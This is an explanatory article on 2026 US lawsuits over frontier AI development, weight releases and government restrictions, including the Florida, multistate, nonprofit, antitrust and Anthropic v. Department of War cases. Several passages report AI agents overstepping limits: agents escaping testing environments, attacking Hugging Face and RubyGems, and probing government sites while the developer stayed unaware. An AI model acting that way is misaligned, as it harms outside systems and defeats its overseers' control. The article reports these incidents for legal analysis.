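# Court challenges to the release of frontier AI model weights and to AI deployments

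## What is being released, and what can a court order?

Court challenges to frontier AI are lawsuits over whether a company may build, use, sell or publish one of the most capable AI models of its day. Some plaintiffs want a judge to stop a developer, while others want a judge to lift a government restriction on a model. Several such suits began in the United States in 2026. They rely mostly on law that predates the technology, including the law on consumer protection, unfair business practices, and public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety).

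How much a court can achieve depends on how the developer offers the model. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall one whose file it has already published.

### Weights and forms of release

A trained AI model is largely a very big file of numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model responds to what a user types. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing by comparison, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run and alter the model.

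Developers put models to use in roughly three ways. The most private is internal deployment, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be used inside the companies first, and some never to be released outside them. In hosted deployment, customers send requests to the developer's servers, through an app or their own software, and receive answers but not the model's weights. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

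Internal deployment is the easiest of these to reverse, because it involves only the company's own staff and machines. Hosted deployment is nearly as easy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do after launch: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, update safeguards, investigate abuse, revoke access and discontinue the model. For example, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to keep two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from foreign nationals. Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Anthropic turned both off for everyone in June 2026 and later restored Fable 5 with nationality checks.

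Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, it loses all of those controls over each downloaded copy. Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards, retrain the model and pass it on. Websites that host the file can take it down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but not to a determined person who finds a copy elsewhere. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. The paper adds that the largest models need so much computing power and expertise that, at the frontier, the danger comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

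This ranking concerns access to the model, not the effects of its use. In July 2026, agents running on experimental models that OpenAI was testing internally got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company. OpenAI could shut the agents down, but that did not undo the intrusion. Internal deployment can also be hard to challenge in court, because outsiders may not know it is happening.

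### Why plaintiffs ask for orders and not for money

The usual remedy in a civil case is damages, which the defendant pays for harm the plaintiff has already suffered. Damages may be enough for a small or local injury, and a judge who thinks they are has good reason to refuse anything more. They are inadequate for a catastrophe, because a court can collect only what the defendant owns and money can't bring back people who have died.

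Open-weight release adds a problem of proof. Tse and colleagues note that the developer cannot trace a particular misuse to its source, so the victim may never learn whose model caused the harm or who was running it. Even a victim who knows both may not know whom to sue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats responsibility for harm as an open question when someone other than the developer has modified the model.

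Plaintiffs ask for an injunction, a court order that forbids a party from doing something or, less often, requires it to act. A judge can punish disobedience as contempt of court, with fines or even jail. According to the law firm Bona Law, a court can issue an injunction at the end of a case or while the case is pending, and federal law sets a high standard for the early kind because the defendant has not yet had a full chance to defend itself.

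The details for federal courts are in Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which Elias, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies*, reprint. The orders that matter here are these:

- A temporary restraining order (TRO) is an emergency order that holds matters still until a hearing. A judge may issue one without notice to the other side, but only if sworn facts clearly show immediate and irreparable injury before that side can respond. An order of this kind lasts at most 14 days, and the judge can extend it for a like period for good cause.
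- A preliminary injunction forbids or requires conduct until the court decides the case. The other side must have notice. Florida's courts call it a temporary injunction.
- A permanent injunction has the same force, but comes after the plaintiff has won.
- A declaratory judgment states what the parties' legal rights are and commands nobody. A developer determined to publish could ignore it without being in contempt, so it suits disputes with a government better.
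- A stay suspends a lower court's ruling while a higher court reviews it.

"Irreparable" in these definitions means harm that a later judgment or payment cannot put right.

Rule 65 also requires the order to describe in reasonable detail the act it forbids. "Do not publish the weights of this model" meets that standard. An order not to build unsafe AI would need much more detail, and the parties would argue about what counts as unsafe. A plaintiff who wants a TRO or a preliminary injunction must normally also give security, a sum to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. The federal government is exempt. A charity that wants to delay a product worth billions might be unable to provide the amount the judge sets, in which case the order might never take effect.

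### Who sues whom

Private parties may sue a developer. On 12 November 2026, a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California state court to halt development of the most advanced models (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). They sued under California's law against unfair business practices and also claim that the companies are causing a public nuisance (Excélsior, *Organizaciones demandan a OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta y Google para frenar la IA*). Private plaintiffs have the hardest time showing that they have standing to sue, because the harm they fear would fall on everyone.

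A state may sue a developer, usually through its attorney general, who acts for the public and does not need to have been personally injured. Florida has asked a judge to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, as Stan (2026) reported on 28 September in *Stop calling it safe*. California then sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The suit accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California wants an injunction, civil penalties and abatement, which is an order to clear up the nuisance.

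In the remaining kind of suit, a developer or a user sues a government that has restricted a model. Legion, which makes AI tools for lawyers, sued the US government in federal court in Washington over the order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. Some of Legion's software developers are Canadians working from Canada, so the nationality checks prevented them from using the model even after it became available again. Legion described its harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential", arguing that no company can recover a competitive position lost during a suspension (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*).

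Legion's claim shows that either side can argue irreversible harm. A government can restore access to a hosted model in an afternoon, but the user may already have lost customers for good, and a developer under an injunction could claim the same harm from a delayed release. Still, a developer that wins after six months can publish then, though late and perhaps after heavy losses, whereas a plaintiff that wins after publication cannot get the weights back.

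### State courts, federal courts and removal

The United States has federal and state courts. Federal courts hear only certain cases, mainly claims under federal law and disputes between citizens of different states. Jurisdiction over the second group, called diversity jurisdiction, requires more than $75,000 to be at stake, according to a Massachusetts federal court ruling on dialysis products, available on Justia. State courts hear nearly everything else, including most claims of nuisance and unfair business practice. Federal courts also require plaintiffs to have standing, which means a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the court can redress. State courts follow their own standing rules, some of which are less strict.

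The plaintiff picks the court, but a defendant sued in state court can move the case to federal court if the plaintiff could have filed it there. This is called removal. The statute, set out in *District Courts; Removal of Cases from State Courts (Sections 1441-1455)*, gives the defendant 30 days to file a notice of removal. Once the defendant has filed the notice and sent a copy to the state court, the state judge must stop work on the case. Any injunction the state judge has already issued stays in force until the federal court changes it. If the federal judge finds that the case does not belong in federal court, the judge remands it, or sends it back to state court.

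Two limits on removal to federal court affect the 2026 suits. First, defendants cannot remove a diversity case if any of them, properly joined and served, is a citizen of the state where the plaintiff sued. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so the nonprofits' suit there looks hard to remove on diversity grounds. Second, a state is not a citizen of any state for diversity purposes. In 1972 a federal court sent Ohio's suit against three chemical makers over mercury in Lake Erie back to state court, partly for that reason, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ohio v. Basf Wyandotte Corporation* (1972).

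Florida's case also went to federal court and back. The state sued OpenAI in June 2026, and a federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Removal can therefore delay a case by weeks, even when the developer loses the argument for it.

### An imaginary suit, day by day

Suppose a developer based in Washington State announces on day 1 that it will publish the weights of a new model at noon on day 22. If it published without warning, nobody could sue in time to stop the release. The dates and parties are invented, but the steps are ordinary.

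On day 4, an Oregon nonprofit files a complaint in state court there. The complaint sets out the facts, a public nuisance claim, and the order the nonprofit wants. The nonprofit also files a motion for a temporary restraining order (TRO), supported by sworn statements from experts on what the model could help people do. The judge sets a hearing for day 8.

On day 7 the developer removes the case to federal court, so the hearing on day 8 does not take place. The nonprofit starts again before a judge who has never seen the papers. It could ask her to send the case back, but arguing that request would take days it does not have. Worse, she may decide without being asked that the nonprofit lacks standing, in which case she has to return the case to Oregon state court anyway.

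On day 10 the judge hears both sides. The release is still 12 days off, so she refuses a temporary restraining order and schedules a hearing on a preliminary injunction for day 18. She asks whether the developer will hold the release until she has ruled, and it declines. At the hearing the experts disagree about how dangerous the model is. She issues her decision at 4 p.m. on day 21.

If the judge grants the injunction, the nonprofit posts its security and the file stays unpublished. The developer can appeal without waiting for a trial and ask for a stay of the injunction. A stay would let the developer publish that same day, so the ruling on it may matter more than the ruling on the appeal.

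If she refuses, the nonprofit has only 20 hours left to act, so the usual 30 days for filing an appeal don't help. It files an appeal and asks for an injunction pending appeal, which would restrain the developer while a higher court considers the case. It normally has to ask the judge who refused for this injunction before asking the court of appeals.

At noon on day 22, with no order in place, the developer uploads the file and the weights become public. Within minutes strangers have copies, and an injunction against the developer does not bind them. Under Rule 65, an order binds only the parties, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and people who act in concert with them and have actual notice of the order. A student abroad who downloaded the model for her own use belongs to none of these groups.

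The appeal continues. The lawyers file their briefs over the following months, and the developer argues that the case is moot, meaning no order could now help the plaintiff. If the company had launched a hosted service on day 22 instead of releasing the weights, the court of appeals could order it to shut the service down in month five, and every user would lose access.

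## Who has sued to stop frontier AI, and where do the cases stand?

Most plaintiffs in the 2026 suits want to stop companies from building new models, whether or not anyone plans to publish the weights. Florida, a group of eight states, and four nonprofits have sued for such orders. A group of subscribers has sued for the opposite reason, alleging that the developers agreed to slow down. The rulings reported by mid-November 2026 settled only procedural points, so the plaintiffs' claims about the models' dangers remain allegations, except where a company has admitted them.

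These disputes have reached the courts partly because the federal government has done little to regulate AI. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a light national standard in place of state rules, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. His administration has avoided large-scale regulation for fear of losing ground to China, and states and private groups have turned to lawsuits instead (Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*).

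### Florida against OpenAI and Sam Altman

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. It filed on 1 June 2026 in the state circuit court for Highlands County, against five OpenAI entities and their chief executive, Sam Altman. It wants to hold Altman personally liable. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is mostly about ChatGPT as a consumer product. The state alleges that OpenAI marketed the chatbot as safe and reliable while knowing it could encourage violence and self-harm, make teenagers dependent on it and collect young children's data without their parents' consent. The ten counts include unfair and deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

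In June, Florida asked the court to declare the sale of ChatGPT in the state a public nuisance, permanently ban the practices it considers unlawful, and award damages and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. It did not expressly ask the court to stop OpenAI from building new models.

The parties then spent the summer disputing which court should hear the case. Florida had disclaimed any federal claim, but one of its counts treats alleged breaches of federal children's privacy rules as an unfair practice under Florida law. In July the state called the arguments for federal court "frivolous" and "preposterous", according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). The federal judge sent the case back to state court, holding that a state claim built on a violation of federal law did not give the court jurisdiction. The judge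 also held that the case did not fall under "complete preemption", the doctrine that federal law sometimes takes over a subject so fully that a state claim about it counts as a federal one (Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026)).

On 28 September, back in Highlands County, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), he wants the judge to order OpenAI to:

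- stop developing new AI models unless an independent outside party supplies guardrails and approves the work;
- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT;
- collect no data from under-13s unless a parent has verifiably agreed and the service properly checks ages;
- stop marketing ChatGPT as safe, reliable or accurate, and warn users of its risks at every login;
- stop ChatGPT from presenting itself as having feelings, consciousness or the capacity to think, which includes a ban on first-person language;
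- stop prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

Only the first item concerns future models, and it goes beyond what the June complaint expressly requested. So does the demand to keep minors off ChatGPT altogether, since the complaint asked only for notice, parental consent and similar safeguards for children under 13. OpenAI could object that a temporary order should not give a plaintiff more than it seeks in the final judgment. Florida could reply that its complaint includes the usual request for any other relief the court finds appropriate, and that the Hugging Face attack happened after it filed.

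The evidence for the other five items is mainly about children. Florida argues that the free version of ChatGPT has no age verification and that the paid version asks for an age but cannot check it. The motion relies on research finding that 20% of preteens already used AI chatbots, that 24% of adolescent users had shared personal information with one, and that teenagers who spend more time on ChatGPT are lonelier. That last correlation could arise because ChatGPT makes teenagers lonely or because lonely teenagers use it more.

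Florida bases its request for a ban on new models on what OpenAI's agents have done. Besides the Hugging Face attack, Stan lists an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempts to hack US government websites, and an agent's access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. The state also cites an OpenAI board member's warning about losing control of AI systems, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. OpenAI has disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so Florida should have little trouble proving that it happened. Applying a Florida consumer statute to those incidents is harder, because the known targets were companies and governments, while the statute protects people who buy and use products in Florida.

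Florida also argues that it doesn't have to prove irreparable harm, because the statute expressly allows injunctions. If the judge accepts this, the state will face an easier test than a private plaintiff would.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded publicly by pointing to the company's announcement on Friday 25 September, three days before the motion, that it was pausing training of its most capable models and would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards (WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026)). The pause resembles what Florida wants, but OpenAI decides which models count as its most capable and when the safeguards are good enough. Florida's proposed order would apply to every new model and let an outsider decide whether the safeguards are good enough. The voluntary pause may or may not weaken Florida's request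 for an injunction, but OpenAI could end it early without being held in contempt.

Pusateri added that OpenAI would work with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". The objection is more to singling out OpenAI than to restraint itself. An order against OpenAI alone would leave its competitors free to keep training.

OpenAI's legal defences are easier to see in other cases. In October it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three private suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which two people died. Two of its arguments, as Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, are that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a product. If the second argument also succeeded in the attorney general's case, it would defeat the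 counts on defective design and failure to warn, which depend on product liability law. It would be much less effective against the trade practices claim on which the motion relies.

The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to court records that Hindustan Times cites.

### The eight states

In mid-October, eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits against OpenAI, alleging that it concealed the risks ChatGPT posed to public safety (Nagle, 2026, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT’s Safety*). They filed separately in courts across the country, so several judges may have to decide similar questions and could reach different conclusions.

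Like Florida's complaint, these suits are largely about what the chatbot has said to people. The states allege that it coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They seek financial penalties. They also want an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure those models are aligned with human values, Hindustan Times reports. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment after the filing.

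This second request does not follow directly from the harm. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to hurt herself is a present danger from a hosted product, and a court could address it by ordering changes to that product. A model that helps to build its own successor is a different danger, so the states would need a broader argument to connect the two, for instance that a company that has misled the public about ChatGPT cannot be trusted with a more powerful system. A judge could accept all the evidence on ChatGPT and still find that it does not justify an order on self-improvement.

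### The nonprofits' suit in San Francisco

Four nonprofits filed the broadest suit on 12 November in San Francisco Superior Court. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) lists the plaintiffs as Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, SpaceX Super Intelligence. Naming five developers partly answers OpenAI's complaint about being singled out, though a California order would not bind developers outside the case, such as those in China.

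The nonprofits accuse the companies of knowingly building systems that do not consistently act as intended and that nobody can reliably control. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* also reports their concern about recursive self-improvement, in which a company's current models develop its next ones without human intervention. The nonprofits cite as evidence recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and attacked government websites.

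The groups rely on California's unfair competition law, which lets a plaintiff treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice. The breach here appears to be public nuisance. The groups allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems, according to HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*, an AI-assisted summary of other outlets' reports. The claim about computer systems may be the stronger one, since intrusions have already happened. The groups also say they had to divert money and staff from other work, which bears on whether they have standing to sue.

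The plaintiffs want what Atkins calls a freeze, but reports differ on what it would cover. The Hindustan Times reports that they want an order against further development of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Under that order, a company could still release a model it had finished beforehand. HeadTopics reports that they want the judge to halt both development and deployment of new models long enough for safety measures to catch up.

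Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving the papers to answer in court, so no formal response was due before mid-December.

### The suit against slowing down

On 18 September, ten days before Florida's motion, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI division and Google in federal court in the Northern District of California. They claim that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, and that subscribers will therefore get less for their money. They want to represent all paying subscribers nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

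The alleged agreement took place largely in public on 12 September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, SpaceX's Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, each responded in agreement that day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

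The main dispute is likely to be whether this amounts to an agreement. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain competition, but each may make the same choice independently. Public endorsements of an essay might show a commitment to act together, or only that four executives held the same opinion. Amodei recognized this difficulty, writing that it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled such discussions, and he suggested a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations (CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

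The subscribers accept that a company may slow down on its own, and they do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Under that theory, OpenAI's training pause of 25 September would be lawful if the company decided on it alone. A court order against several developers would also fall outside the theory, because they would be following a judge's order rather than an agreement with each other. A settlement in which all five defendants in the nonprofits' case promised the same pause would be legally riskier, because it could look like the kind of agreement the subscribers object to.

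SpaceX's AI division tried to leave the joint case and move to private arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to let the company separate from the case (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling is not a finding that anyone made an unlawful agreement.

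### Executives' warnings as evidence

All these plaintiffs, except perhaps the eight states, rely partly on the executives' own public statements. The nonprofits quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and Amodei's 2025 estimate of a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes. Florida cites Altman's speech to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026, in which he agreed that companies should not train models unless they can make a very strong case that people will be able to control them.

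Statements like these are good evidence of what a company knew. Florida argues in its complaint that OpenAI and Altman knew of ChatGPT's potential for harm, including human extinction, and released it anyway. Knowledge also affects the penalties, because the Florida statute treats a violation as wilful if the defendant knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

The extinction warnings also complicate another part of the states' case. Florida and the eight states accuse OpenAI of concealing risks, but its chief executive has spoken publicly about the risk of extinction. The states can answer that the warnings were about a distant catastrophe, while the risks OpenAI allegedly hid were self-harm, violence and dependence among people using the product now. That answer seems right for the consumer claims, but it makes the extinction warnings, which are the main reason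 for a ban on new models, largely irrelevant to those claims.

The warnings are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Altman made the 2015 remark years before ChatGPT existed. Amodei's 25% is one man's judgment, covers many kinds of disaster, and isn't based on any measurement that a lawyer could test in cross-examination. The agent incidents are better evidence because there are logs, victims and, in some cases, the company's own report. They show that developers have temporarily lost control of agents. A plaintiff will need experts to connect those incidents to the risk of a loss of control that nobody can reverse.

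Florida also uses the statements to describe its motion as a rare one that the defendants have already endorsed. It says they have asked the government to "tie them to the mast", as Odysseus had his sailors do so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Uthmeier invited Altman to prove he meant what he said by joining the request, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. Pusateri replied without accepting the invitation.

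The argument has some force on hardship, because OpenAI will find it awkward to tell a judge that slowing down would ruin it when its chief executive wants to slow down. But Altman had endorsed a slowdown across the industry, while Florida's would apply only to OpenAI, so supporting the first is consistent with opposing the second. His support for an industry-wide slowdown also exposes OpenAI to the subscribers' suit, in which the plaintiffs treat that support as his side of an illegal bargain.

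### What the orders would stop

The three requests to restrain development, as the news reports describe them, compare as follows.

| Plaintiff | Defendants | What would have to stop | What would let it resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | OpenAI and Altman | Developing any new model | Independent guardrails and third-party approval |
| Eight states | OpenAI | Developing self-improving models | Assurance that the models are aligned with human values |
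| Four nonprofits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division | Developing the most advanced models and, on one account, deploying them | Safety measures catching up |

All three would apply to training. Florida's wording would also cover a good deal of research, because "any" model includes the small experimental ones that scientists routinely build. The effect on internal deployment is less clear. If testing counts as development, Florida's order would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's agents carried out during testing. If development ends when training does, OpenAI could keep running such models inside the company.

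ChatGPT and competing hosted services would stay online under an order against development. Only Florida's other five requests would change how the existing service works.

None of these plaintiffs is reported to have asked specifically for an order against publishing weights. A ban on development would prevent the release of future models, but a company could still publish the weights of a model it had already trained. To prevent that, an order would also have to cover deployment, as the nonprofits' requested order does according to the broader account of it.

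### Could a judge tell whether a company had obeyed?

Florida's requests about the existing product would be the easiest to check. An investigator can log in to see whether a warning appears, pose as a 12-year-old to see whether the service lets her in, or ask ChatGPT how it feels. The last test would lead to disputes, because a chatbot's answers vary and OpenAI could occasionally break a ban on first-person language without meaning to. "Conversation prolongation" is vaguer still, because a follow-up question can be useful or can be a trick to keep someone talking.

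Training is much harder to observe, because it happens on the company's own computers and leaves no public trace until a product appears. A judge would have to rely on sworn reports, records of computer use or a court-appointed monitor with access to the company. A monitor would still need to know what counts as a new model. According to Florida's complaint, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April. A company that updates its models this often could describe a forbidden new model as an improvement to an old one. The order could avoid this problem by limiting the computing power used in any training run, which a monitor can measure.

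The conditions for resuming work differ a lot in how easily they can be verified. Florida's is fairly practical. Once the judge has decided which bodies are independent and competent enough, the court only has to check whether one of them has signed an approval. No one knows how to certify the eight states' condition, because researchers have no accepted test for whether a model is aligned with human values, and people disagree about the values. If the nonprofits are right that no reliable method of control exists, OpenAI could not meet the states' condition, and the order would ban self-improving models completely.

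It would also be unclear which models that ban covered. An engineer who asks a model to fix an error in its successor's code is already using AI to improve AI, so the judge would have to draw a line between that and full automation. The nonprofits' freeze would be hard to lift, because someone must decide when safety measures have caught up. Unless the order says who decides and by what test, the companies would have to return to the same judge each time they believed they were ready.

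## What happens when the government blocks a model and is sued?

In two other disputes in 2026, companies asked courts to lift federal restrictions. Anthropic sued over a federal ban on its products, and its customer Legion sued over the export order that took Fable 5 offline. Anthropic's case has gone further than any of the suits against developers. Anthropic won a preliminary injunction and a final judgment, but an appeal court ruled against it.

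### Anthropic v. Department of War

The dispute began over a contract that barred the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the department demanded the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

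Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The department then issued formal designations under two statutes, which is why there are two cases. Anthropic challenged one designation and the two announcements before Judge Rita Lin in the federal trial court for Northern California. It challenged the other designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, because the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) sends challenges directly there.

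| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announce the bans |
| 3 March | The department formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in both courts |
| 26 March | Judge Lin grants a preliminary injunction but suspends it for seven days |
| 2 April | The government appeals to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states |
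| 3 June | The department reaffirms its designation |
| 27 August | Judge Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims and decides on a permanent injunction |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the FASCSA designation |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the D.C. Circuit to reconsider |
| 18 November | The government opposes that request |

### The March injunction

Judge Lin ruled 17 days after Anthropic filed. To get an order that early, a plaintiff has to show, among other things, that it will probably win and that it faces irreparable harm. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in the press, which the First Amendment forbids, and had probably violated due process by giving the company no notice or chance to respond. The designation also seemed to go beyond its statute, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a military system, whereas Anthropic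 had stated its conditions openly.

Courts treat the loss of a constitutional right as irreparable in itself, but Judge Lin also had business records showing financial harm. Three deals worth over $180 million in total had collapsed just before closing. Anthropic's finance chief projected that the company could lose hundreds of millions to several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Damages can usually compensate for lost revenue, but the government did not dispute that Anthropic would be unable to recover its losses from it, so the judge treated them as probably irreparable too.

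The government warned that a hostile supplier might sabotage national security systems. This did not weigh against the injunction because the department could still stop using Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) restored the situation before the announcements on 27 February and allowed the department to switch lawfully to other suppliers. Judge Lin set Anthropic's security at $100 because the order did not require the government to buy anything.

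The government had asked for the seven-day suspension so it could seek an emergency stay from the appeals court, and Anthropic did not object. Government lawyers filed a notice of appeal a week after the ruling, as AP (2026) reported, but never asked for the emergency stay. When they requested another seven-day suspension in August, Judge Lin refused. The government had complied with the injunction for five months and could not identify any harm it had caused.

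### How a court reviews an agency's decision

Challenges to federal agencies usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The judge checks whether the agency stayed within its powers, followed the required procedure and gave a reasoned explanation, not whether it chose the best policy. She sets the decision aside if it was "arbitrary" or "capricious". The decision must be final, and she normally considers only the record on which the agency acted. An agency with a sensible reason and an adequate record will often win.

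In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided the case without a trial because the important facts were undisputed. Judge Lin noted that the government's whole rationale for designating Anthropic came from a four-page memorandum, which Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth had ordered the designation. The day after the department finalised the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic to say the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. Lin concluded that the government's stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

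The main concern in the memorandum was that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Anthropic's technical witnesses explained that the company cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Its lawyers then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a later version. The judge replied that the department tests each version and decides whether to install it, so nothing justified acting without notice.

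She contrasted this with freezing a suspected terrorist group's assets, where a warning could give the group time to move the money. An imminent release of weights looks more like that case than like the use of Claude on a military network, because a developer with advance notice could publish before the government acted. An agency trying to stop a release would have a better reason to act first and hear objections afterwards, if a statute gave it the power to do so.

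When an agency loses under the APA, the usual remedy is vacatur, which cancels the decision. While a case is pending, a judge can also postpone the decision's effective date, as Judge Lin did in March. Sometimes a court sends a flawed decision back to the agency but leaves it in force while the agency corrects it. The Ninth Circuit has done this where vacatur could have caused regional blackouts. Judge Lin saw no comparable danger in cancelling the designation. She also decided on a permanent injunction, because vacatur would not have covered the President's directive or stopped agencies from carrying it out again.

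### The D.C. Circuit's opposite result

A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one, partly because of the wording of the statutes. FASCSA has no "adversary" requirement and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation in this sense, regardless of Anthropic's motive.

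This reading of the words is possible but very broad. Developers routinely train their models to refuse some requests, so most developers could be supply-chain risks under this test. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in dissent that Congress had in mind threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The ruling also puts developers in an odd position, because the Pentagon may exclude a supplier over guardrails it does not want while Florida is suing OpenAI for having too few.

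Differences in statutory wording can't explain why the courts disagreed about the Constitution. MeriTalk reports that the D.C. Circuit majority found no retaliation because it concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for the company's views on AI policy. The majority also held that prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision satisfied due process. Judge Lin had reached the opposite conclusion on both points from much the same events. The judges also treated Claude's past refusals differently. Judge Lin gave little weight to an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which Anthropic had promptly worked to fix. The D.C. Circuit counted refusals against the company even though Anthropic had since resolved them, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

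For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' defence work, while the California injunction protects Anthropic from the wider bans. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises contractors to treat the FASCSA order as binding despite the California ruling. The Ninth Circuit had paused the government's appeal against the March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled, but it does not have to follow that court's decision.

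After the department reaffirmed its decision in June, Anthropic also filed a second petition in Washington so that it would not lose on the technicality of having left the newer decision unchallenged (Foretek 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). In October it asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government answered that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

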